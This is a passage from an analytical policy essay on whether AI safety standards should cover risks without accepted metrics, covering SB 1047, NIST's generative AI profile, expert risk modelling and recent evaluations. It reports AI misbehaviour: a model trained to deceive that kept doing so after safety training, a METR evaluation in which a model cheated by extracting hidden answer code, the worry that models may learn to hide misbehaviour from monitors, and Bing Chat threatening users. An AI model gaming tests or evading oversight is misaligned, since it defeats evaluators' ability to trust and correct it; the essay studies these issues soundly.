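Lofgren's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while Californians already suffered from discrimination and misinformation. Many AI and biosecurity researchers shared this concern, according to Politico. Some suspected that warnings of catastrophe helped the leading AI companies by distracting regulators from existing harms or burdening smaller competitors.

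In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Senator Wiener wrote that his bill was about "very tangible" threats, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks on the power grid, and not about extinction. He also explained that California considers bills one at a time, so no single bill has to cover everything. He listed nine others, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions, and noted that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of them.

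Wiener's reply works for a legislature like his, which began that session with more than 50 AI bills. A standards committee can take on less, particularly because civil society experts have so little time for the work. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, so each biology test it runs leaves noticeably less money for everything else.

Even so, there is little evidence about how much attention one kind of risk takes from another. In May 2026 NIST reorganised its AI consortium, a group of outside organisations that advises on measurement, into six task groups. FedScoop reported that one covers the bias and limitations of generative tools and another chemical and biological security. A single body can evidently take on both subjects, but NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so outsiders cannot tell whether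 one group gets most of the effort.

Limiting standards to measurable harms would poorly protect the people Lofgren is worried about. Testers can score a model's hacking ability, but discrimination and misinformation lack accepted metrics, so a strict limit could produce standards that cover cyberattacks but omit much discrimination.

Such a rule would also give whoever pays for research power over what the standard covers. If companies fund fifty tests of hacking ability and nobody funds a study of whether radiologists lose their skills, only hacking gets into the standard. The AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury made a broader version of this point to Politico, warning that people can present political choices about "what we decide is the most important thing to measure" as if they were science.

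In December 2023, the month of the committee's letter, a federal advisory committee called NAIAC suggested a more direct remedy. Its *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) recommends that the United States lead both in evaluating models and in measuring AI's effects on people and society, including marginalised communities. A standards body worried about neglecting present harms could also reserve part of its budget and meeting time for them. Either step would give present harms more attention without assuming that the other risks are unimportant.

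### Fixing poor measures in place

Lofgren also warned California against "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science". She did not give this reason, but early requirements can do lasting damage if a committee adopts a bad test and companies then build their products, contracts and compliance departments around it.

Suppose a committee in 2023 had chosen 100 multiple-choice questions about viruses as its test for biological risk, with a limit of 60 correct answers. By the time the standard appeared, two or three years later, most new models might have exceeded the limit. The committee would then have had to fail those models or raise the limit without knowing whether a higher one was safe. Developers could also have trained their models to refuse those 100 questions while still answering similar ones. Companies that had already paid for the test would have had a reason to defend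 it.

The 2026 review *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* shows that this worry is realistic. It argues that designers should work out what they can and cannot measure, use better probabilistic metrics, and connect each benchmark to the real-world outcome it is meant to represent. If existing benchmarks often fall short in these ways, a committee choosing one today could easily choose a bad one.

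Wiener answered that SB 1047 did not fix any particular test in law. The bill referred to NIST guidance and industry best practice, so its requirements could change as those improved. As evidence that guidance was coming, he cited a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models that NIST had published a month earlier. He wrote that the result of waiting for completely clear standards would be "to never enact any legislation at all".

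He was right that the wait could go on indefinitely, since models change faster than committees work. But Lofgren had said that a standardised evaluation was missing, and a draft of best practices did not provide one. A law that refers to outside guidance also becomes weaker if that guidance does, for example if a revision drops a harm from it for political reasons.

The danger of locking a poor measure into a standard is greatest for performance requirements. A process requirement to use the best available test and justify the choice can stay the same while the tests improve. Avoiding premature metrics therefore conflicts with requiring assessors to always reach the same verdict, because an exact test makes agreement easy but is also the hardest thing to replace. A rule that admitted only measurable harms would worsen this conflict, because anyone who wanted a standard to cover a new danger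 would first have to produce a metric and would have a strong incentive to offer one even if it was poor.

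## Why include risks that have no metric?

Most people who want standards to cover unmeasured risks accept that the evidence about those risks is weak, but they disagree with their opponents about what to do in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

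The *International AI Safety Report* recommends no policies, so neither side can claim its support. According to the report, researchers have robust data on some risks, such as AI-generated fakes, but rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. A standard that covered only measurable harms would leave other risks unaddressed until they could be measured. Supporters of a wider scope make four main arguments against waiting.

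### A blank row counts as zero

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than humans. Its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) advises NIST that organisations should not "implicitly" assume a risk is small because they find it hard to measure. The hospital's blank row makes this assumption implicitly, since it has the same effect as a zero although nobody writes one down.

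Suppose a company that sells an AI model lists two risks in its register. One is an outage, which would cost $1 million and which the company's records suggest has a 10% chance of happening each year. The other is an attack that uses the model to shut down a city's hospitals, which would cost $1 billion. No such attack has ever happened, and the company's advisers will say only that the chance is between 0.001% and 1% a year.

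| Risk | Chance per year | Cost if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Attack, lowest estimate | 0.001% | $1 billion | $10,000 |
| Attack, highest estimate | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |

The company has no grounds for leaving the attack out of its ranking. Doing so treats the expected loss as zero, which none of its advisers believes. The lowest estimate is $10,000 a year, and the highest is a hundred times the loss from outages.

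It has no grounds for ranking the attack first either. Averaging the estimates would not help, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average of the lowest and highest expected losses is about $5 million a year. But estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000 are often easier to compare in powers of ten, and the midpoint on that scale is a chance of about 0.03%, or an expected loss of $316,000 a year.

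If another adviser joins and lowers the bottom of the range to 0.000001%, the ordinary average hardly changes, but the midpoint in powers of ten falls to 0.001%, or $10,000 a year. That one guess moves the attack below the outage in the ranking, even though nobody has learned anything new about attacks.

The register is still useful because it narrows the question. The two expected losses are equal when the chance of an attack is 0.01%, so the company only needs to find out whether the chance is higher or lower than that. Even this may be impossible, because probabilities for unprecedented events are so unreliable, but it is easier than finding the exact figure.

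The company can also check whether a safeguard is worth buying across the whole range of estimates. If a safeguard costs $2,000 a year and halves the risk, it saves at least $5,000 a year even on the lowest estimate, so the company should buy it. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk pays for itself only if the chance of an attack is above 0.2%, and the advisers cannot say whether it is. The first argument therefore justifies listing the risk in the register and taking cheap precautions, but it does not show that every unmeasured risk is urgent.

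### Which harms get measured?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that what researchers measure depends partly on how easy a harm is to study, who pays for the research and what companies disclose. A standard limited to measurable harms could therefore leave out serious harms that researchers have not yet measured.

Some forms of bias in language models are easier to measure than others. A developer can train a model not to insult a group of people, and a tester can count the insults that remain. But such models still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is much harder to detect. If a standard counted only insults, developers would report steady progress while the subtler bias continued.

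Even an established measure may track something other than what it is meant to measure. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which Ren and colleagues found that many of the harmlessness benchmarks they examined mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. If a developer's safety score rises with each new model, the developer may have made its models more capable without making them safer.

Money also influences what researchers study. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI research conference. Casper and colleagues also cite a study by Birhane and colleagues of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which researchers appealed to technical performance far more often than to users' rights or ethical principles. The research may be sound, but it leaves some questions unstudied.

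Companies also hold evidence that they have little reason to share. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong. Other evidence is never written down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against documenting dangers, since an opposing lawyer could use the records in court.

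A good safety record can mislead people too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this success contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. A machine with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each use has about a 39% chance of completing nine uses without a failure. Nine successes are therefore weak evidence that a machine is safe, especially if one failure would kill everyone on board.

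Casper and colleagues then compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They set a passage from a 2024 letter by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress beside 1965 testimony about tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. This is the weakest part of their case. The passages do sound alike, but that doesn't show whether Lofgren was right or wrong, since people who ask for more evidence are sometimes right.

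People who worry about catastrophes also influence what researchers study. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition omits them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2026 edition is meant to complement other assessments, but a committee that relied on it alone would miss those subjects. The way research topics are chosen therefore supports NIST's position that the lack of a metric does not make a risk low or high.

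### Standards that arrive after the harm

Standards take 18 to 36 months to write, according to Roberts and Ziosi, whose range the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, repeats in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). If a committee waits until a harm has happened before it starts work, people will have no standard for at least another year and a half.

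Views about loss of control changed much faster in 2026 than a standard can be developed. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* stated that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By September, a UN scientific panel had reported on the attack. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that the conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. A committee that proposed a standard on loss of control in August 2026 could expect to publish it between February 2028 and August 2029.

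AI agents would probably be much more capable by then. The *International AI Safety Report* says that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If the length of those tasks kept tripling each year, it would grow about fivefold in 18 months and 27-fold in 36. Progress could also slow down or speed up, and the report does not predict which.

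But rapid change is also a problem for committees that start early. A committee that wrote detailed rules in 2024 for agents that barely worked would probably have described the wrong failures. Early work is more useful on things that change slowly, such as definitions and the contents of an incident report, because companies can then record the first incidents in a form others can compare.

Agencies can also issue guidance outside formal standards. NIST and two US security agencies issued their voluntary practices for AI incidents by October 2026, about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Three months may be fast enough for a harm that starts small and happens repeatedly, but guidance issued after a deadly first incident would not help the people who died in it.

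### Harms that nobody can undo

Developers can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, but they cannot recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that users can more easily remove such a model's safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them. It describes loss of control as having "no clear path to regaining control". There is more reason to investigate a harm before it happens if it may be permanent.

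Suppose a developer suspects that its tests have missed a dangerous use of a new model. Three more months of study would cost $5 million in lost sales and have an even chance of finding the danger if there is one. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it after the first incident, and the loss will be $10 million. If the developer has published the weights, the misuse will continue and the loss will be $400 million.

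For the model on the developer's servers, three months of study would prevent $5 million of a $10 million loss if the danger is real. The study also costs $5 million, so the delay would only break even if the developer were certain of the danger. For the open-weight model, the study would prevent $200 million of a $400 million loss if the danger is real, so the delay is worthwhile if the chance of danger is more than 2.5%.

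Irreversibility lowers the probability at which caution is justified, but the developer still has to judge whether the chance is above 2.5%. The calculation also assumes that money can make up for the first incident. If that incident could kill people, the developer would have reason to study the model before releasing it in either form.

Whether a harm is permanent has little to do with whether anyone can measure it. Deaths from wrong drug doses are permanent, and a hospital can count them. Doctors who have lost skill at reading scans could probably regain most of it with practice, though there is no accepted measure of the loss. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to prioritize some unmeasured risks but not others.

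Delaying a model's release can also do harm. Open-weight models have significant research and commercial benefits, especially for people with fewer resources, who are among those harmed if a developer holds a model back.

### What did MIRI and GovAI researchers ask NIST to change?

NIST's April 2024 draft of its Generative AI Profile listed twelve risks, including "Human-AI Configuration", which covers how people and AI systems work together. NIST put misalignment, badly specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under that heading. It cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give deceptive outputs, and the model continued to give them after the researchers applied standard safety techniques.

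MIRI wanted a separate category for misalignment risks, which it defined as those that arise when an AI system's objectives, actions or behaviour do not match human values, intentions or expectations. It argued that these risks need their own measurements and safeguards and can arise without any interaction with a user. MIRI conceded that AI systems at the time lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment dangerous, and that the risks "may seem speculative".

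MIRI also commented on action MS-1.1-015, about tracking and documenting risks. MIRI wanted organisations that could not measure a risk to assess whether it was safe to continue. This would have linked the record of an unmeasured risk to a decision, which NIST's framework mostly fails to do.

Another MIRI proposal went too far. If a developer found that a system could cause large-scale harm, it would have to make a case before continuing, and that case "should guarantee" that the system would not cause harm. No developer could honestly guarantee that, so the proposal would in effect have banned those systems.

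Six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, sent comments in their own names. Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on NIST’s Draft Profile on Generative AI*, proposed six more risks:

- job losses from automation
- persuasion and deception
- accidents
- collective failure, as when many employers use the same biased hiring model
- loss of control
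- election interference.

Murray and colleagues also wanted organisations to keep a register of all identified risks, monitor emerging ones, and produce quantitative or semi-quantitative estimates of likelihood and impact to use when deciding whether to release a model. MIRI, by contrast, wanted developers to make a deliberate decision when they had no estimate.

In July 2024 NIST published the final text, which still had twelve categories. They did not include MIRI's category or any of the six risks from Murray and colleagues. NIST had also removed misalignment and deceptive behaviour from its description of Human-AI Configuration, and added a sentence that excludes speculative risks from future systems.

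Some of the concerns appear elsewhere in the final profile. NIST discusses deception under confabulation, giving the example of a language model that falsely claims to be human. It mentions effects on labour markets and warns that systems may fail together when many organisations rely on the same model. The actions on emergent risks and on plans to halt a system also meet some of the requests. But NIST did not expand MS-1.1-009, its action on risks that cannot be quantified, to include MIRI's question of whether it is safe to continue.

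NIST did not explain in the profile why it removed misalignment. It said it had limited the profile to risks with an "existing empirical evidence base", but that is not a convincing reason, because the draft had cited an experiment on deceptive behaviour. The experiment showed that deception could survive safety training, but it had a serious limitation. The researchers had deliberately trained the model to deceive, so the experiment did not show whether deception would arise by accident. NIST could have kept misalignment in the profile and stated this limitation.

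### Where would inclusion stop?

People can imagine far more harms than any company could study. Suppose somebody adds a $1 trillion catastrophe to the company's register, with a chance of between zero and 1% a year. At 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, a thousand times the highest figure for the hospital attack, and nobody can prove that 1% is wrong. Somebody else then adds a $1 trillion loss from *not* releasing the model, perhaps because it would have helped to cure a disease, with the same range. The register now seems to justify spending almost any amount, both on releasing the model and on holding it back.

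Precaution can also cause harm, and people can sometimes measure it. Suppose an AI system would help a hospital's doctors find five tumours a year that they now miss. If the hospital waits a year to study whether its doctors will lose skill, which is a harm nobody has measured, five patients will probably go without a diagnosis.

The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants governments to stick to existing regulation until they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of earlier computer systems. He complains that discussion of those added risks is still mostly "research questions and hypotheticals".

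Casper and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the type of rule. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would produce some of the missing evidence.

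They list 15 such measures, including incident reports, documented shutdown procedures and independent risk assessments. None of the measures is specific to one risk, which partly answers the worry about endless lists of risks. A company that has a system for reporting incidents can use it for another hypothetical harm with almost no extra work. Risk assessments are different, because assessors have to decide which harms to look into. If each harm took one person two weeks to assess, a list of 100 would take about four years.

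Government registration of expensive models is one process rule, and Casper and colleagues call its downside "practically negligible" because at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration but less so for independent assessments. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most burdensome measures. This is little evidence that a small company could afford them, although a threshold based on computing power or cost would exempt most small companies.

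Another worry is that process rules lead to more burdensome ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information from process rules persuaded policymakers to go further, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This is a good answer for laws, but companies can decline to follow voluntary standards. If they already avoid writing down dangers for fear of lawsuits, recording unmeasured risks would mean voluntarily creating evidence against themselves, and the most cautious legal departments may refuse. NIST's action on recording such risks has this weakness.

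Companies have acted on at least one unmeasured risk without spending unlimited amounts on it. The *International AI Safety Report* says that several developers released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They did this without knowing the probability of an attack. However, they had test results to guide them, which they would not have for a harm that somebody had only imagined.

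Senator Wiener's concern about waiting endlessly for standards also applies to waiting for evidence. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Oreskes and Conway, who wrote about the early study of global warming and the ozone layer that "there are always more questions to be asked". Anyone who wants to exclude a risk until there is enough evidence should therefore say what evidence would be enough, and those who want to include it should say what would justify dropping it.

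These replies work well for requirements to record, report and investigate risks, because one procedure can cover many risks and a mistake wastes a limited amount of money. They are less useful for expensive measures, where the company with the register still cannot tell whether to buy the $1 million safeguard, and the hospital still has to weigh five tumours against a loss of skill that it cannot estimate. A company also cannot use these replies to decide which of the 100 harms to investigate first, so a standard that covers unmeasured risks also needs a rule for which ones to include.

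## How far can testing and estimation reach?

A company that lists a hundred possible harms could rank them more easily if it had a test or estimate for each. Tests of AI models have become much more ambitious, but two careful measurements published in 2026 left the most important questions open.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

AI models outscore experts on several written tests of biology, but these scores do not show whether the models help beginners do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

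From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory attempting five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

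The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 AI users did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). The trial gave no sign that AI helped people finish, but nine finishers were too few to rule it out. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

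The researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome. The AI users did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

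This offers some reassurance that these models don't make novices ten times as successful, but it doesn't show whether they doubled the danger.

The trial's participants also used models that developers have since replaced. They began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available to them only on day 28. The paper appeared six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from frontier models, partly because more skilled users might get more out of the models. Two-fifths of the AI users never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

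### One model, three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how well they do software work by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

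The result depended on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model tries four long tasks, solves one honestly, cheats on two and fails the last. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure and 75% if it counts as success. If the testers discard the two dishonest attempts, the rate is 50%, but it is based on only two tasks.

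Each of the three treatments has some justification. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to without cheating, and finding a hidden answer is a skill that an attacker could use. METR's suite also has few long tasks to spare. The Decoder reported that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, but an assessor who relies on a trend is most likely to be wrong about a model that breaks it. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says the company's review did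 not change any conclusions.

The model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous behaviour. METR might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding. METR says evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell which, and ordinary pre-release tests do not provide that access.

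### Breaking a harm into links

Even a perfect test of a model would cover only part of the path to a disaster. The biology trial, for example, left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. To estimate the whole risk, assessors usually break the harm into a chain of events and estimate each event.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which researchers at SaferAI proposed in 2025. Assessors choose a scenario with a particular kind of attacker, target and method of attack. They estimate how often attackers try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows, using historical records of attacks without AI where these exist. Experts then use a model's test results to judge how much AI changes each figure.

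Suppose assessors want to know how likely criminals using an AI model are to cut off a town's water supply. They divide the path to that outcome into three steps and give each step a range of probabilities.

| Link | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criminals get past the model's safeguards | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| They then break into the water company's network | 2% | 20% | 10 |
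| They then cut off the supply before staff can stop them | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| All three | 0.002% | 2% | 1,000 |

The assessors' least certain estimate varies by a factor of 20, but the estimate for the whole chain varies by a factor of 1,000. If 50 groups try each year, the town's supply might fail anywhere from once in a thousand years to once a year.

This overstates the uncertainty, because the assessors are unlikely to be wrong by the maximum amount in the same direction on every link. They can allow for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each link, multiplies the three values and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and the values follow a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten. Then 90% of the results will fall between about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 200,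 a factor of about 60. This range is much narrower than before, but still three times as wide as the range for the least certain link.

The factor of 60 depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Most current models of AI risk rely on this assumption, but Jackson and colleagues consider it rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. If the assessors have underestimated the system's hacking skill, their figures for the second and third links will both be too low. If the errors on those two links always move together, the factor of 60 becomes about 250.

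Assessors could estimate how strongly each pair of links is connected, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five links to 45 for ten. Adding detail to the model may therefore only add more guesses.

A chain can be useful even if nobody believes the final figure. Halving the probability of any one link halves the probability of the whole chain, whatever the other numbers are. The water company can therefore compare two safeguards without knowing how likely an attack is. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models that give different estimates of the expected damage but point to the same safeguard as the best. They suggest that this agreement may matter more for decisions than accuracy.

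The chain also helps the assessors decide what to study. If an exercise with the water company's staff narrowed the third range from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, the range for the whole chain would narrow from a factor of 60 to about 18. The same improvement in the first range would narrow it only to about 47.

### Who supplies the numbers?

Without records, most of the figures in such a chain come from expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities or ranges from specialists. In a Delphi survey, for example, experts give their estimates separately, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking such a panel which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage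 points. Experts can discuss this more easily than "How dangerous is the model?", and testers can then check whether a model completes the task.

The water example needs people who understand both water systems and AI. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that such people are rare and that the procedure is slow and expensive. Skilled general forecasters might fill some of the gaps, but participants doubted that the forecasters' skill would extend to highly technical questions. Experts also need data to start from. If the tests of a model are poor, asking a panel to interpret them doesn't reduce the uncertainty, which carries over into the panel's judgement.

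Some researchers have had language models imitate the experts. This is cheap, and in some studies the models' answers have correlated closely with those of people. But if human experts exaggerate a risk fivefold, a model that imitates them well will do the same. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the method is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

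### Methods from nuclear power and aerospace

Engineers have estimated the risk of rare disasters for decades. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) notes that probabilistic risk assessment became prominent during the Apollo space programme. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study to apply the method to a catastrophic failure in a complex system, a nuclear reactor.

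The method uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers then fill in the probabilities from how often parts such as pumps and valves fail, which lets them estimate the chance of a meltdown even at a reactor that has never had one.

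Wisakanto and colleagues explain that assessors cannot easily divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they might with a system of pumps and valves, and that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare such a system to a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

The adapted method starts with a systematic list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its environment lets it do and the areas of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths from these features to possible harms, and also work backwards from the harms. They then estimate each risk's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions.

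The bands avoid the false precision of a single figure, though they may still be too narrow. For example, the range for the water supply, from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 200, falls across three tenfold bands. The written record is probably the greater benefit, because a critic who thinks the assessors overrated the water company's defences can find that assumption and see how much the result depends on it. The systematic list also makes assessors less likely to consider only the dangers everyone already talks about.

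### Writing disasters for insurers

No list of possible disasters is complete, and assessors cannot give a probability to a disaster they have not thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose paying people to think of more. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and aim to move events from the third group to the second.

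Their model is an exercise in terrorism insurance. US law requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One official scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, including the street corner and wind direction. An insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area and add up the claims.

Carpenter and colleagues would repeat a similar cycle for AI:

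1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters, who did not write the story, estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for any real events that occur.
4. The agency combines the figures for real and imagined events.
5. It publishes the story and the revised estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle starts again.

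Suppose the underwriters expect an event like the one in the story once every 200 years, with a loss of $4 billion. The expected loss is then $20 million a year. An analyst who studies only past events might still have, say, a 25% chance of thinking of this danger. On average, such an analyst would miss $15 million of the $20 million.

This calculation, a simple case of one in the paper, shows how far the analyst's estimate falls short of the underwriters' estimate, but not that the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe that has not happened offers "no reality check". They allow for errors in the estimated losses, but assume that these average out to zero. If underwriters instead tend to exaggerate, writing more stories will add to the exaggeration.

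The terrorism exercise is also a better precedent for estimating costs than probabilities, since it mainly covers insurers' losses. Assigning a probability to a specific scenario is harder, because the chance that a bomb will explode at one street corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. Underwriters have to estimate the chance of any sufficiently similar event, which requires a judgment about what counts as similar enough.

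Of these methods, only scenario writing mainly aims to find new dangers. A standards committee could use the scenarios to list risks even if it ignored the underwriters' figures.

### A numerical limit on risk

Campos and colleagues propose that each AI developer state its risk tolerance as a number. Ideally, the tolerance would combine probability and severity, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer could describe a harmful scenario in words and set a maximum probability for it. One of their examples is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

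Campos and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one for every 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable. In both industries a public authority sets the limit. Campos and colleagues think regulators should eventually set the limits for AI through a democratic process, and that developers should set their own in the meantime.

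A developer cannot check a yearly probability directly, so it would translate its tolerance into two things it can measure: what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. This extends the idea of a capability threshold, because the developer now uses its risk estimate to determine how strong the safeguards must be for a stated risk tolerance and a given level of capability.

Suppose the developer of the model in the water example will tolerate a 1% chance per year that criminals use it to cut off the town's supply. With 50 attempts a year, the simulated range gives a yearly chance between 0.4% and 22%, with a midpoint of about 3%. At the low end, the developer already meets its limit. At the midpoint, it has to make criminals about 70% less likely to get past the model's safeguards, and at the high end about 96% less likely.

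The exact limit of 1% therefore doesn't produce an exact requirement. A developer that wanted to spend little could choose the low end and truthfully report that it was within its tolerance. Requiring developers to use the high end would prevent this, but some would then pay for much stronger safeguards than they needed.

A stated tolerance is still better than none. A developer accepts some level of risk whenever it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders cannot see how much unless it states a limit. If two developers published limits of 1% and 10% for the same scenario, a regulator could ask the second why its limit is higher. But the policy objection to relying on probabilities for unprecedented events also applies to these limits, and a published limit would be a poor basis for a fine.

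### Gaps that the methods' supporters admit

People who develop these methods are fairly open about the methods' weaknesses. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, for example, co-wrote the proposal for a numerical tolerance and both 2026 papers on open problems.

Perhaps the most serious gap is that assessors can model only a few scenarios, so their total is likely to be a lower bound on the risk. Suppose a developer models five kinds of attack and finds a yearly chance of 0.1% for each. The total of about 0.5% seems to satisfy a limit of 1%, but the attacks the developer left out might add another 3%. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that lower bounds could help people compare safeguards. But a developer needs an upper bound to show that a system is safe enough.

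The baseline can also move. Many AI developers assess a model's marginal risk against a baseline, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that their baselines differ and include their own previous models and competitors' models. If a developer allows each release to be 10% riskier than the last, ten successive releases can pass the check and leave the risk 2.6 times as high as it was at the start.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, these methods are still poorly suited to discrimination and loss of control. There is also no agreed way to add up different kinds of harm. A developer might find that a model has a small chance of helping with a biological attack and a large chance of treating job applicants unfairly. It could weight each risk and add them up, but the total would depend mostly on the weights.

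Risk models also go out of date. Most describe one attack against one set of defences, while real attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, workshop participants broadly agreed that assessors should update a model when the evidence changes, such as after a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates. Participants also worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

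These gaps affect existing rules. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk but does not define the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify. Two companies could therefore use very different methods and both claim to comply.

### How accurate have AI risk estimates been?

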